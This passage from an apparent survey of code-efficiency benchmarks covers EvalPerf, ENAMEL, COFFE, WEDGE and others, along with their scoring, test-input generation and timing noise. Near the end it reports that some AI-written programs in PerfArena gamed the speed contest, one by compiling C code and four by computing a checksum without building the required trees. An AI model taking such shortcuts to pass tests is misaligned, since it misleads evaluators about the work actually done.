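The slowest program determines where the doubling stops, which can be a weakness. If the correct programs for the Fibonacci problem included the one that calls itself twice, a scale of 32 would need about 7 million calls, or 0.7 seconds at ten million calls per second. A scale of 64 would need about 34 trillion calls, or 40 days. The benchmark would have to stop at n = 32, where the loop takes only 32 steps, too few for a test to usefully distinguish it from the doubling method. ENAMEL's separate levels avoid this, because a program that fails one level doesn't affect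 the inputs that other programs get at the next.

### Which problems can test speed

Liu and colleagues then dropped problems where speed was hard to measure. They kept a problem only if it had at least ten correct programs and the fastest executed more than 10,000 processor instructions, roughly what it takes to print "hello world". The programs also had to fall into at least four groups that needed clearly different amounts of computation. To see whether the new inputs helped, they applied the same filters using the most demanding inputs that EvalPlus had already generated.

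| Problems remaining | EvalPlus inputs | EvalPerf inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At least ten correct programs | 342 | 342 |
| More than 10,000 instructions | 204 | 271 |
| At least four groups | 25 | 121 |

Liu and colleagues describe their inputs as 4.8 times more performance-exercising. This figure is the ratio of usable problems, 121 to 25, and doesn't mean that programs took 4.8 times as long on the new inputs.

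EvalPlus had added many inputs to each problem, but only 25 of the 342 problems had an input that separated the programs into four groups. The last column shows that efficiency isn't an issue for many simple problems. Of the 271 problems with enough computation, 150 didn't have four distinct levels of efficiency among their correct programs, even on inputs designed to expose the differences.

### Counting instructions instead of seconds

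EvalPerf measures a program's efficiency by the number of instructions the processor executes, which modern processors count in hardware. Running times are noisy, especially for short runs, but a program's instruction count varies by at most a few hundred between runs, and most of EvalPerf's tests take billions of instructions.

The instruction count only approximates running time. Fetching a number from main memory can take about a hundred times as long as adding two numbers already in the processor, so a program that jumps around a large table may execute fewer instructions than another and still finish later. The count also doesn't measure memory use. *PerfArena* (2026) instead measures the latency, energy consumption and peak memory of programs generated by 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in seven programming languages.

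To score programs, Liu and colleagues sort the correct ones for a problem from slowest to fastest and start a new group wherever the instruction count drops by more than 20% plus √(10,000 / t) from one program to the next. Here t is the slower program's instruction count. The threshold is 30% for a program with a million instructions and barely above 20% for one with a billion. It is higher for small runs because they are noisier.

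Suppose ten programs take 900, 850, 800, 300, 290, 280, 270, 80, 76 and 20 million instructions. The counts drop sharply after 800, 270 and 76, which splits the programs into groups of three, four, two and one. EvalPerf keeps the slowest program in each group as a marker, here 900, 300, 80 and 20. It assigns each marker the percentage of programs that are in its group or a slower group, here 30%, 70%, 90% and 100%.

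A new program's Differential Performance Score (DPS) is the percentage assigned to the fastest marker it beats. If it takes 50 million instructions, it beats the markers at 900, 300 and 80 million, so its DPS is 90. The normalised version counts groups regardless of how many programs each contains, so the same program scores 75 for beating three of the four markers. Unlike in ENAMEL, wrong answers don't lower a model's score, because it is averaged over only the problems the model solved.

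Liu and colleagues chose DPS because average speedup can be misleading. If model A's programs are twice as slow as model B's on 99 problems and 100 times as fast on one, A's average speedup over B is (99 × 0.5 + 100) / 100 = 1.495, so A appears faster overall. DPS limits each problem's score to 100.

DPS compares each program with others written by language models, so if none of the 21 models finds the best algorithm for a problem, a program that uses the second-best one can still score 100. In ENAMEL, by contrast, an expert's clever trick can leave a reasonable program with a score near zero. This helps explain why one version of GPT-4 Turbo had a DPS of 88.5 while another had an eff@1 of 0.470 on ENAMEL.

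EvalPerf scores for three models varied by at most 0.4% across two desktops, a workstation and a server. The marker programs run on the same machine as the new ones, so differences in hardware mostly cancel out. But a benchmark with consistent scores may still fail to distinguish efficient programs from ordinary ones. When Le and colleagues timed the fast solutions supplied with four benchmarks, including ENAMEL and EvalPerf, only 6.11% were significantly faster than the ordinary reference solutions.

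### Model size, training and prompts

Liu and colleagues tested open models from 2023 and early 2024, plus GPT-4 Turbo. They compared two models only on problems that both had solved, because otherwise a model could look efficient just by failing the harder problems.

Larger models wrote correct code more often, but their code wasn't reliably faster. In 12 comparisons between a larger and a smaller model of the same family, the larger one had a higher DPS seven times and a DPS more than 1% lower four times. The biggest gain was 14%, from the 1.3-billion- to the 6.7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeekCoder. The biggest drop was 6%, between two versions of StarCoder2.

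Newer models show a similar pattern on data science programs. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) tests 16 models. GPT-5.4 solved the most tasks, 66.9%, and its correct programs scored 71.7% for efficiency. GPT-5.4-mini solved 47 fewer tasks but scored 71.6%. Kimi-K2.5 had the highest efficiency score of any model, about 13 points below the 86.6% of the human reference solutions. HumanEval's reference solutions had no such clear lead over models in ENAMEL. The leading model varied by software library, which suggests that efficiency depends partly on knowing each library's details.

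Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of following instructions, had a clearer effect in EvalPerf. It made correct programs more efficient in every comparison except the one with StarCoder2-15B, with a gain of 19% for DeepSeekCoder-6.7B. Liu and colleagues found this surprising because the tuning wasn't designed to make code faster. They suggest that training on high-quality code improves several qualities at once.

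Prompting models to write fast code did not consistently make it faster and often made it less correct. One prompt asked for an efficient, fast implementation, and another also asked the model to think step by step. For DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, DPS fell from 89.9 with the ordinary prompt to 86.3 with the first and 81.8 with the second. GPT-4 Turbo's DPS rose from 88.5 to 90.5 and 91.5, but its pass@1 on MBPP+ fell from 73.0% to 71.2% with either prompt. The DPS figures cover all the problems each model solved, so part of the change may come from solving different ones.

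Scores from 2026 are only a little higher. Hajizadeh and Jana ran the current version of EvalPerf, which has 118 problems, and found a normalised DPS of 75.5 for GPT-4o mini, 79.6 for GPT-5 mini and 81.5 for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 76.3 in 2024. Their method of comparing fast and slow programs raised the newer models' scores to between 84 and 90, so the benchmark could still show improvement.

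### Scoring time and memory together

ENAMEL scores only time, and EvalPerf uses memory only as a limit when it generates inputs. Memory is harder to score because a program can often save time by using more of it, as the set-based program for finding three numbers that sum to zero does. Another O(n²) program needs almost no extra storage. It sorts the list and then, for each number, moves two markers inward from the ends of the remaining list. Qiu and colleagues noted that a benchmark covering both time and memory might need a different reference solution for each.

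*BEST* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, takes this approach with 440 programming tasks, each divided into subtasks with their own difficulty levels and resource limits. For each subtask, experts supplied strong reference solutions that balance speed and memory differently, so a program doesn't have to match a single ideal. Its score, dual@k, combines speed and memory efficiency. The dataset is available with its test cases on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, in separate C++ and Python versions.

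Shen and colleagues tested 50 models and found that they often struggled to write efficient code, especially code that limits memory use. A program can waste memory without being slow. For example, a loop that computes the 10,000th Fibonacci number only has to keep the last two values, which take less than 2 kilobytes. A program that stores the whole sequence in a list does the same additions but needs more than 4 megabytes. Both programs could pass if only time were limited, but a 1-megabyte limit on the stored numbers would reject the second.

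## Methods for generating inputs that expose slow programs

EvalPerf has a language model write programs that produce large inputs, because the model can't reliably write such inputs directly. Later methods also have the model write code to generate inputs, but do more to ensure that the inputs are valid or slow down inefficient programs.

### Size and structure

*TRACE* (2025), which measures the speed of code translated between programming languages, also uses generator programs because large inputs can exceed a model's length limits. In *COFFE*, Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025) tried two prompts asking GPT-4o to write stress tests for complete programs directly. The reference solution failed on 15% of the tests from one prompt and 35% from the other.

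A generator program avoids the length limit, but a random input can be easy even when it is enormous, as with primality testing.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A slow program walks from each node to the root separately, so its running time depends on how deep the nodes are. If a generator attaches each new node to a random earlier one, a tree of 100,000 nodes takes about 1.1 million steps, or a hundredth of a second at 100 million steps a second. If the nodes form a single chain, the same program takes 5 billion steps, or 50 seconds. An efficient program visits each node once in either tree, adding one edge to the parent's distance.

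A random tree of a million nodes takes about 13 million steps to process, while a chain of only 6,000 nodes takes 18 million. An input can therefore slow a program through its structure as well as its size.

He et al. measured how much each kind of input adds to a test suite's precision, the share of programs accepted by the suite that the official tests or judge also accept. Language models wrote the programs, and the problems came from two contest sites.

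| Inputs in the suite | Precision, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Precision, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Small inputs that a model writes directly | 42% | 81% |
| The same, plus random inputs from generator programs | 65% | 91% |
| The same, plus inputs aimed at flawed solutions | 79% | 93% |

For the last row, the model described several flawed programs, such as brute-force ones, and wrote generators for inputs meant to make them fail. These inputs helped a lot with the weaker model's programs but only a little with GPT-4o's. The figures count both slow and wrong programs, since the inputs target both. Of the incorrect programs from the three models tested, 30% exceeded the time limit, compared with 15% of the incorrect human programs.

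### COFFE's contracts

COFFE is a benchmark of 756 Python problems. Of these, 398 ask for a single function and come from HumanEval and MBPP, and 358 ask for a complete program and come from CodeContests and APPS. Peng and colleagues kept only the complete-program problems that at least one of their models had solved.

The test generator STGEN first has a model add contracts, which are assertions about valid inputs, to the reference solution. For example, "assert n > 0" stops the program with an error if n is zero or negative. Contracts can specify an input's type, its size, or a relation between inputs, such as three lengths that must form a right triangle. The model writes one assertion at a time, and STGEN discards any that fails on the existing correctness tests.

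The model then writes the stress tests as code. An expression test is a single Python expression for each argument, such as one that builds a list of a million random numbers. It suits functions, which have a fixed number of arguments. A generator test is a Python function that builds the whole input. It suits programs whose first line of input gives the number of lines that follow. STGEN runs the reference solution on the generated input, and the contracts stop the run early if the input is invalid.

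Contracts can also be wrong. The correctness tests use small inputs, so a model might infer a size limit that the problem doesn't have, and every large input would then violate the contract. After five conflicts between contracts and tests, STGEN asks a model whether the contracts or the tests are wrong and has the faulty part rewritten. Le and colleagues' generator has a similar repair loop, with separate model agents for writing, diagnosing and fixing tests.

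The reference solution ran without failing on about 99% of STGEN's tests, compared with 65% to 95% for three simpler prompting methods. STGEN writes 20 tests for each problem, and COFFE keeps the five that take the most instructions to run. This rule favours large inputs, including those that are equally demanding for efficient and inefficient programs.

Peng and colleagues ran 20 Llama 3.1 programs for each problem and measured how widely their instruction counts varied, to see whether the tests distinguish efficient programs from inefficient ones. The relative standard deviation rose from 19.1% with the original tests to 27.3% with the new ones for functions, but only from 15.7% to 17.6% for complete programs.

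### Beating the best reference solution

COFFE's metric, efficient@k, uses the formula for pass@k but counts only correct programs that take fewer instructions than the best reference solution.

Peng and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier. Four of them show the pattern:

| Model | pass@1, functions | efficient@1, functions | pass@1, complete programs | efficient@1, complete programs |
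|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 34B | 64.7 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 | 79.9 | 47.0 | 78.8 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.3 | 39.6 | 89.1 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 44.6 | 90.8 | 43.0 |

They concluded that models write correct but inefficient code, especially for complete programs. But the metric exaggerates the problem, because a program that takes one instruction more than the best reference solution gets no credit. The standard is also higher for complete programs, which are compared with the fastest of about 67 reference solutions, while a function has only one. So models could score lower on complete programs even if they wrote equally good code for both.

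On functions, GPT-4o's correct programs had an average speedup of 8.28 over the reference solutions, although only 57% of them were faster. A few very large gains must account for most of that average.

### WEDGE: searching for one program's weakness

STGEN makes its inputs without seeing the programs that the benchmark will judge. WEDGE, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, introduced, starts from a particular program and looks for inputs that slow it down. It works in four steps:

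1. WEDGE runs the program on its existing tests and counts the instructions each one takes. It picks two inputs that resemble each other but differ greatly in cost, and records how often each line of the program runs on both.
2. A language model compares the two records, finds the lines that account for the difference, and states a condition on the program's variables that marks the slow behaviour.
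3. The model writes the condition as code and inserts it into the program as a branch.
4. A fuzzer, a tool that repeatedly alters inputs and keeps those that reach new branches, searches for inputs that satisfy the condition.

Yang and colleagues argue that this makes the model's task easier. Suppose a program uses quicksort deep in its code. A model can easily predict that quicksort will be slow if the list reaches it in reverse order. Finding an input to the whole program that produces such a list is much harder, so WEDGE leaves that to the fuzzer.

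An ordinary fuzzer flips bits and bytes, which breaks the format of most contest inputs. WEDGE therefore has the model write a custom mutator, a function that changes an input while keeping its format. It then tests the mutator in a three-minute trial run.

### The two-variable equation

Their main example is a Codeforces problem. Given whole numbers a and b up to 100 and c up to 10,000, a program must decide whether ax + by = c has a solution in non-negative whole numbers x and y. The slow program tries x and y in two nested loops that each run up to 10,000, whatever c is. It skips sums above c but keeps looping, and stops early only if it finds a match. If there is no solution, it goes through about 100 million pairs.

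EvalPerf's method produced a generator that ignored its scale setting and always returned a = 99, b = 100 and c = 10,000. These values are nearly the largest allowed, but x = 0, y = 100 is a solution to ax + by = c, so a program whose inner loop runs over y stops at its 101st attempt.

WEDGE's conditions included that a and b differ by at most 5 and that neither divides c. The input 97, 99 and 9,407 satisfies both. Its numbers are all smaller than EvalPerf's, but it has no solution, because 9,407 is the largest number that can't be made by adding 97s and 99s. So the program has to try every pair, about a million times as many as before. A better program would take 97 steps, trying each x up to c/a and checking whether b divides c − ax.

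The condition is only a rule of thumb, since the input 3, 5 and 8 also satisfies it and has the solution x = y = 1. The printed mutator also puts no upper limit on c, so it can produce invalid inputs. WEDGE therefore discards the fuzzer's invalid inputs and keeps the ten slowest of the rest for each program.

### What WEDGE's tests found

Yang and colleagues chose 300 CodeContests problems on which correct programs varied most in how much computation they used. WEDGE produced tests for 207 of them. Dropping the problems for which the competing methods had no valid inputs left 154 problems and 33,020 C++ programs. They measured computation by instruction count, averaged over five runs. They released their tests as PerfForge.

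The WEDGE paper compares WEDGE with prompting a model directly for a test generator and with two versions of EvalPerf's method, one that sets the input scale using the slowest available solution and one that uses a random solution. Slowdown is relative to the default CodeContests tests.

| Method | Average instructions (hundred millions) | Average slowdown | Median slowdown | Share of programs it slowed most |
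|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEDGE | 5.96 | 363× | 1.65× | 59% |
| Direct prompting | 3.87 | 275× | 1.52× | 15% |
| EvalPerf, slowest solution | 3.23 | 146× | 1.63× | 12% |
| EvalPerf, random solution | 3.21 | 166× | 1.54× | 14% |

WEDGE's average slowdown is more than twice EvalPerf's, but the medians are nearly the same. For a typical program, scaling up the input worked about as well as WEDGE, and the large average comes from a minority of programs with weaknesses that WEDGE found. In clock time, the median program ran about 4% longer on the directly prompted tests.

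On problems that limit inputs to under a kilobyte, programs executed on average three times as many instructions on WEDGE's tests as on tests from direct prompting, compared with 1.5 times over all problems. This fits the idea that WEDGE mainly adds structure.

Yang and colleagues also removed parts of WEDGE to see which mattered. Without the inserted branches, the average instruction count fell from 596 million to 402 million. With the fuzzer's ordinary mutator instead of the custom one, it fell to 154 million.

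Yang and colleagues then tested whether the inputs help a model improve code by applying Effi-Learner to 280 slow Python programs. Effi-Learner shows a language model a program, along with measurements of where it uses time and memory, and asks for a faster version.

| Information given to the model | Instructions saved, GPT-4o | Instructions saved, DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| The code alone | 31.4% | 20.5% |
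| Measurements from the default tests | 39.9% | 35.0% |
| Measurements from PerfForge | 49.3% | 40.3% |

The better tests added about nine percentage points for GPT-4o and five for DeepSeek V3. The gain was smaller for running time, which GPT-4o cut by 26.5% with PerfForge and 22.6% with the default tests.

Better tests can also reveal speedups that weak tests miss. Measured by instruction count, one model trained to speed up C++ programs made 4.4% of them at least 10% faster on the default tests, but 30.4% on PerfForge. For another version of the same model, the figure rose only from 16.2% to 18.8%, so the difference varies a lot.

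### Klear-CodeTest: anticipating brute force

In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated tests for reinforcement learning, where the tests have to work on programs that haven't been written yet. They collected contest problems with at least two accepted solutions. Their dataset has 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each.

A model reads one accepted solution, estimates its time complexity, and considers which brute-force programs would run out of time on large inputs. It then writes code that generates 80 regular inputs and 20 corner cases. The prompts suggest structures for common problem types, including chains and stars for trees, strings of only the letter a, and large primes for problems involving factors.

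To validate an input, Fu and colleagues run both gold solutions on it under the problem's time and memory limits. If the outputs match, they keep the input and use the shared output as the expected answer. If a solution runs too long or the outputs differ, they return the error to the model, which has up to three rounds to fix its generator. After two rounds, around 80% of the problems had satisfactory tests.

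Fu and colleagues' tests accepted 91.4% of the correct programs written by three DeepSeek models and rejected 87.8% of the incorrect ones. The older generated tests in CodeContests accepted 89.1% and rejected 84.3%. These rates are hard to interpret because Fu and colleagues labelled a program correct if it passed all the suites combined, including their own. Their suite should therefore accept every correct program, not 91.4% of them.

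They also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with each set of tests. Its pass@1 on LiveCodeBench was 54.1% before training, 57.3% after training with existing tests and 59.1% with the new ones. The results don't show how much of the 1.8-point difference comes from catching slow programs.

Training used only 16 randomly chosen tests per problem. If only three of a problem's 86 tests exposed a slow program, a random 16 would miss all three about 53% of the time, and the program would then earn full reward.

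### Validity, cost and dependence on the program

| Method | How it checks inputs | Main cost per problem | What the inputs target |
|---|---|---|---|
| STGEN (COFFE) | Contracts and a run of the reference solution | Model calls, plus up to 20 minutes of measurement | The largest workloads the model can describe |
| WEDGE | A validation program, plus agreement among 95% of correct solutions | Up to ten programs, with an hour of fuzzing each | One program's weakness |
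| Klear-CodeTest | Two gold solutions that agree within the limits | Up to three rounds of model calls | Brute-force programs the model can imagine |

Agreement between solutions doesn't guarantee that an input is legal. In the equation problem, direct prompting produced a test with a = 3, b = 5 and c = 10,002, which is above the limit for c. Two gold solutions could easily agree on the right answer, so Klear-CodeTest's check would keep the test. A correct program whose results table only has room for values up to 10,000 could then crash and lose its reward.

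A separate validation program would catch this if it enforced the limit. Yang and colleagues tested their validators only on legal inputs, so their tests don't show whether the validators reject illegal ones. Shi and colleagues tested theirs on both illegal inputs that should fail and unusual legal inputs that should pass.

The methods need very different resources at scale. He et al. spent an average of $0.23 per problem on model calls, or about $6,000 for 26,600 problems. Fuzzing each of Klear-CodeTest's problems for ten hours would take about 280,000 hours, or 32 years on a single machine running one search at a time. WEDGE also needs existing tests that include a suitable pair of inputs, and its fuzzer can't handle inputs larger than 10 megabytes.

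### Hard for one program, easy for another

Two slow programs for the same problem can have different worst cases. Quicksort picks one item, the pivot, splits the others into smaller and larger ones, and sorts each part in the same way. It is fast when the pivot splits the list evenly. Insertion sort takes items one at a time and moves each back past any larger ones. These are the approximate numbers of comparisons for simple versions of both, on 100,000 different numbers:

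| Order of the list | Quicksort, first item as pivot | Quicksort, middle item as pivot | Insertion sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 million | 2 million | 2.5 billion |
| Already sorted | 5 billion | 1.5 million | 100,000 |
| Reversed | 5 billion | 1.5 million | 5 billion |

Both versions of quicksort would pass a suite with only random lists, and insertion sort would pass one with only sorted lists. Quicksort with the middle pivot would pass even a suite with all three lists, although someone who knows the pivot rule can construct a list that makes it quadratic too.

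Some inputs are slow because of a weakness in one implementation rather than because of their size. Yang and colleagues describe a program for a card game in which two players can end up repeating the same moves forever. The program doesn't detect the repetition and plays ten million rounds before giving up. A program that records earlier positions would stop as soon as one came back.

Passing a fixed suite shows only that a program is fast on the input structures in that suite. If the inputs are legal and the time limit is fair, the number of slow programs the suite catches is a lower bound on the actual number. This also applies to suites with much larger inputs, such as DMC-Optim's.

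Inputs tailored to each program find more faults. Shi and colleagues tailored them by having a model read a submission and calculate its worst-case number of operations. But different programs then face different tests, so the results are less suitable for ranking models. Tailoring inputs with a method like WEDGE is also too slow for use in training. Fu and colleagues trained with a batch size of 128 and 16 attempts per problem, or about 2,000 programs per step, so an hour of fuzzing for each program would take about 2,000 machine-hours per step.

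## Timing generated code against human solutions

ENAMEL compares a generated program with the fastest one an expert could write, and EvalPerf compares it with programs by other language models. Other benchmarks use solutions that programmers posted on contest sites, which is a closer test of whether a model writes slower code than a person would. In their results, generated code ranges from three times as slow as human code to faster than most of it. Much of that spread depends on which human solutions and test inputs the benchmarks use.

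### Popular answers from LeetCode

*EFFIBENCH* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,000 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. Each problem calls for a standard technique such as sorting or binary search. The reference solution for each is the most-starred answer on the site's discussion forum. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a test generator for each problem, which produced 100 tests of different sizes.

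For every generated program that passed all its tests, Huang and colleagues divided the running time by the reference solution's. They did the same for peak memory and for total memory, which is memory use summed over the whole run. A program that holds 100 megabytes for two seconds has twice the total of one that holds them for one second, so total memory increases with running time as well as with the amount of memory held.

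None of the 42 models matched the efficiency of the human reference solutions. GPT-4's correct programs took 3.12 times as long on average and used 6.36 times as much total memory. In the worst cases, they took 13.89 times as long and used 43.92 times as much memory. StarCoder2-15B, the most efficient open model, took 2.59 times as long as the reference solutions.

Huang and colleagues describe the references as the most efficient solutions on the site, but forum readers may also give stars for clear explanations. As in ENAMEL, weak models often looked efficient because they solved only the easy problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo's pass@1 rose from 42.3% to 49.3% between two versions, while the relative running time of its programs rose from 3.18 to 3.40.

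The gap in running time had nearly closed for some models by 2025. Le and colleagues quote measurements by Islam and colleagues on 298 LeetCode tasks that all 20 models tested had solved. The reference solutions took 74.16 milliseconds on average, DeepSeek-V3's programs took 75.64, or 2% longer, and GPT-4 Turbo's took 147.95.

Mercury uses 256 LeetCode problems and compares each program with a range of past human submissions. Its Beyond score is a pass rate that gives faster programs more weight. A correct program that is faster than 70% of the human submissions adds 0.7, and a wrong program adds nothing. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, notes a clear gap between pass rates and Beyond scores. Some gap is unavoidable, since the two figures are equal only if every correct program is as fast as the fastest human submissions, a standard few programmers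 would meet.

### What 62% of human efficiency means

In *EffiBench-X*, Qing, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to C++, Java, JavaScript, Ruby and Go as well as Python. They collected 623 problems from five contest sites, favouring ones released after October 2023 because models were less likely to have seen them in training. When a problem had no human solution in one of the languages, they had OpenAI's o3-mini translate an existing solution without changing its algorithm. Some of the human references are therefore machine translations, although the researchers resubmitted solutions to the original sites where they could and kept only accepted ones.

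For a correct program, the time score is

s = min(T_human / T_model, 1)

where T_human and T_model are the two running times. A program that takes twice as long as the reference scores 0.5, and one that is faster than the reference scores 1. A program that fails any test scores 0. Qwen3-32B had the highest average, 62.2%, which Qing and colleagues describe as about 62% of human efficiency.

That figure mixes wrong programs with slow ones. Dividing it by pass@1 gives the average time score of the correct programs:

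| Model | Time score | pass@1 | Average time score of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.2% | 70.4% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.3% | 72.8% | 84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8% | 56.2% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.8% | 79.4% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 43.6% | 56% |

Qwen3-32B lost about 30 points to wrong answers and other failures, and only 8 to slowness in its correct programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most problems but lost far more points to slowness than Qwen3-32B did. Its correct programs averaged only 53% in C++, compared with 83% in Python. DeepSeek-R1's correct programs averaged 90% in Python and 71% in Java.

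The score also understates the speed of programs that are as fast as the reference. Suppose timing noise makes such a program's ratio 0.9 half the time and 1.1 the other half. The cap turns 1.1 into 1, so the program scores 0.95 on average.

### Percentiles for newer models

LeetCode shows users what percentage of human submissions their accepted program beats on running time and memory. *EvoCodeBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used these percentages to rate seven models on 100 recent problems in five languages. GPT-5.2 solved 84 of the problems in Python, and its accepted programs beat 68% of human submissions on time on average. Gemini 3 Flash's beat 73% and Claude Opus 4.5's beat 65%. A typical human submission beats about half, so these programs were faster than typical. They also used more memory than typical, and GPT-5.2's beat only 38% of submissions on memory.

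The percentages leave out programs that LeetCode rejected for being too slow. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accepted Python programs ran faster than 61% of human submissions, but only 42 were accepted, and another 37 exceeded the time limit. In each of the other four languages, 36 to 42 of its programs exceeded the limit, compared with 4 to 6 of Claude Opus 4.5's. Zhang and colleagues attribute the timeouts to poor choice of algorithms but don't explain why the two models differ so much.

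*PerfArena* covers the newest models but compares them only with one another, because its team found no set of human solutions for all its problems and languages. It therefore can't show whether any model's code is faster than a person's. On 99 LeetCode problems in seven languages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the fastest code. Correct programs from the other models took 1.14 to 1.61 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's. These gaps are small compared with the threefold gap between GPT-4 and EffiBench's references.

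Human solutions have a clearer lead over generated code in data science. On the 131 *DSEffi-Bench* tasks that six leading models all solved, the models' efficiency scores ranged from 55.1% to 76.7%, all below the human reference solutions' average on the whole benchmark.

### Why correct programs are slow

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Performance analysis of AI-generated code*, compared four coding assistants with reference solutions and then read the slow programs to find out what was wrong with them. They tested GitHub Copilot, Copilot Chat running GPT-4.1, and small versions of Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder. The table gives the share of each assistant's correct programs that ran measurably slower than the reference:

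| Assistant | HumanEval | MBPP | EvalPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 28% | 17% | 72% |
| Copilot Chat | 33% | 47% | 75% |
| Code Llama 7B | 13% | 16% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 32% | 14% | 77% |

The jump on EvalPerf may be due to its much larger inputs, which make inefficiency easier to detect. It may also be due to the stricter reference that Li and colleagues used there, the most efficient of the several solutions that EvalPerf supplies for each problem.

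Two of the researchers independently sorted the faults into four groups, with eleven subtypes:

- Inefficient function calls include choosing a slow library function when a faster one exists, and recursion that goes too deep.
- Inefficient loops include unnecessary nesting and building a long string by adding one piece at a time, which can copy the whole string at every step.
- Inefficient algorithms include adding up an arithmetic series term by term when a formula gives the sum directly.
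- Poor use of the language includes unused variables and hand-written versions of operations that the language already provides.

One HumanEval task asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A generated program repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger until they were equal. For 1,000,000 and 1, that takes 999,999 subtractions, while the usual method, which uses the remainder after division, takes one step. An unused variable, by contrast, adds the same tiny amount of time however large the input is, so a program can count as slow in this study even if its running time grows no faster with input size than an efficient program's.

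The mix of faults differed between the two assistants. Among Copilot's slow MBPP programs, Li and colleagues counted 76 cases of inefficient algorithms, 66 of inefficient loops, 65 of poor language use and 59 of inefficient calls. For Copilot Chat, they counted 57 cases of inefficient algorithms, 31 of inefficient loops, 2 of poor language use and 113 of inefficient calls.

Automatic code checkers were a poor guide to which code was slow. On MBPP, Copilot Chat received the fewest warnings of any assistant (66) but had the most slow programs (393). Two experts reviewed 50 warnings across all the assistants and judged that only 23 pointed to a real slowdown.

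Li and colleagues then put pairs of slow and fast programs into the prompt, one pair for each type of fault. On the tasks that Copilot solved both with and without the new prompts, the number of slow programs fell from 35 to 5 on HumanEval and from 127 to 55 on MBPP, but rose from 67 to 69 on EvalPerf. The examples seem to have taught Copilot small optimizations that matter on short inputs, without helping it on problems where large inputs test the algorithm.

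### Timing noise on small tests

Running times vary between runs of identical code, and a difference of a few microseconds disappears in this variation.

For problem 509, Mercury lists one solution as faster than another, though they differ only in the order of their conditions. Le and colleagues ran both 30 times and found no significant difference in runtime. They point out that Mercury and EffiBench ran each program only once.

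*PerfArena* submitted 1,268 programs to LeetCode five times each. For the typical program, the slowest run took 1.26 times as long as the fastest, and in the worst case it took 8.5 times as long. Memory readings differed by a factor of only 1.05. The variation in runtime affects the percentages LeetCode reports. On an easy problem, where most accepted programs take nearly the same time, a 26% change could move a program past a large share of the others.

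Better conditions greatly reduce the noise. On a dedicated machine, the typical variation between runs was 1.3% for the LeetCode programs, and seven runs gave an average accurate to within about 1.2%. But some problems are too easy to be useful. Only 886 of 1,973 LeetCode problems met the team's minimum standards, which included a median time of at least 10 milliseconds and a gap of at least 10 milliseconds between a fast submission and a slow one.

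Another way to reduce noise is to run a small test many times in a loop. Li and colleagues did this for HumanEval and MBPP, whose tests finish too quickly to time. This makes the measurement more precise but, like adding more small tests, can't reveal slowness that appears only on larger inputs.

Repeated timing runs can also favour programs that store their answers. Among 8,720 accepted LeetCode programs, *PerfArena* found 31 that kept results from one call to the next. In one case, a Java program took 31 nanoseconds per call, while a C++ program for the same problem took 2,500. The Java, C# and Python versions typically took 30 times as long when they had to start afresh on each call.

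A very fast time can also mean that a program did not do the intended work. In another of PerfArena's competitions, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a Python program that compiled and ran C code, which made it 64 times as fast as the next fastest solution. Four other programs were supposed to build large trees and compute a checksum from them, but they used a formula for the checksum and built no trees. The team excluded all five from its speed rankings.

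### Re-timing 1,538 pairs of solutions

Le and colleagues checked whether the benchmarks' tests could detect a known speed improvement. They took 1,538 tasks from EffiBench, ENAMEL, EvalPerf and Mercury, each with an ordinary reference solution and a second solution that was supposed to be faster. They ran each solution 30 times on the benchmark's tests, on a machine running nothing else.

To decide whether the second solution was faster, they used the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares each of the 30 runs of one solution with each of the 30 runs of the other, for 900 comparisons in total. If the two solutions are equally fast, each should win about 450, give or take about 68 by chance. The second solution would then have less than a 5% chance of winning 562 or more, so a result that high counts as significant at the usual 5% level. The test uses only which run was faster, not by how much,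 so a few extreme readings have little effect.

Le and colleagues also calculated Cliff's delta, which is the number of wins minus the number of losses, divided by 900. They call a value of 0.474 or more a large effect, which takes about 664 wins. "Large" refers to how consistently one solution wins, so a program that is always 1% faster scores 1, the highest possible value.

Only 94 of the 1,538 second solutions, or 6.11%, were significantly faster. The effect was large in 92 of those cases, but the average time saved on the significant tasks was only 6.6% to 27.1%, depending on the benchmark.

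| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the "faster" solution | Significantly faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56 (5.6%) |
| ENAMEL | 164 | People optimising the reference | 11 (6.7%) |
| EvalPerf | 118 | People optimising the reference | 16 (13.6%) |
| Mercury | 256 | Fast LeetCode submissions | 11 (4.3%) |

Two of the researchers then read the code for 308 of the 1,444 remaining tasks. In 209 of them, the second solution made a change that should affect speed, usually a different algorithm. In 84, it only tidied the code or swapped in an equivalent built-in function, and in 15, the two solutions were identical. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 classified the other 1,136 tasks and labeled about three quarters as having a change that should affect speed.

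### What the 6.11% measures

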